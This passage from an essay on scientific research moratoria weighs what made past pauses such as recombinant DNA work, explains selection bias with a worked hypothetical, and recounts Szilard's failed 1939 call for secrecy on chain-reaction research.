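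The conditions occurred together in both cases, so these two cases can't show which conditions mattered. The other cases help a little. The case of gene-edited babies suggests that a moratorium can work even if its signatories give up nothing themselves, provided the law and the profession already condemn the act. Neither halt in biology relied on inspectors, which suggests that the pause letter's demand for verification addressed a problem specific to secretive and profitable research. From the table, I would put the most weight on leaders stopping first, because a laboratory that waits for others, as in the threshold model, then has someone to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did something like this when they held back training in 2026, though nobody had organised their rivals to join them.

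The ten cases are a small, non-random sample. The Future of Life Institute picked recombinant DNA because it was a success, and people remember successful halts much better than requests that everybody ignored. As a hypothetical example, suppose scientists have called for 50 research halts and their colleagues complied with 5. If histories mention 4 of the 5 successes but only 3 of the 45 failures, a reader would conclude that 4 of 7 calls worked, or 57%, when the true figure is 10%.

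At least one failed attempt at research restraint is well documented. Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep experiments on nuclear chain reactions secret, in case they helped Germany build a bomb. Several in America were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the others soon did too.
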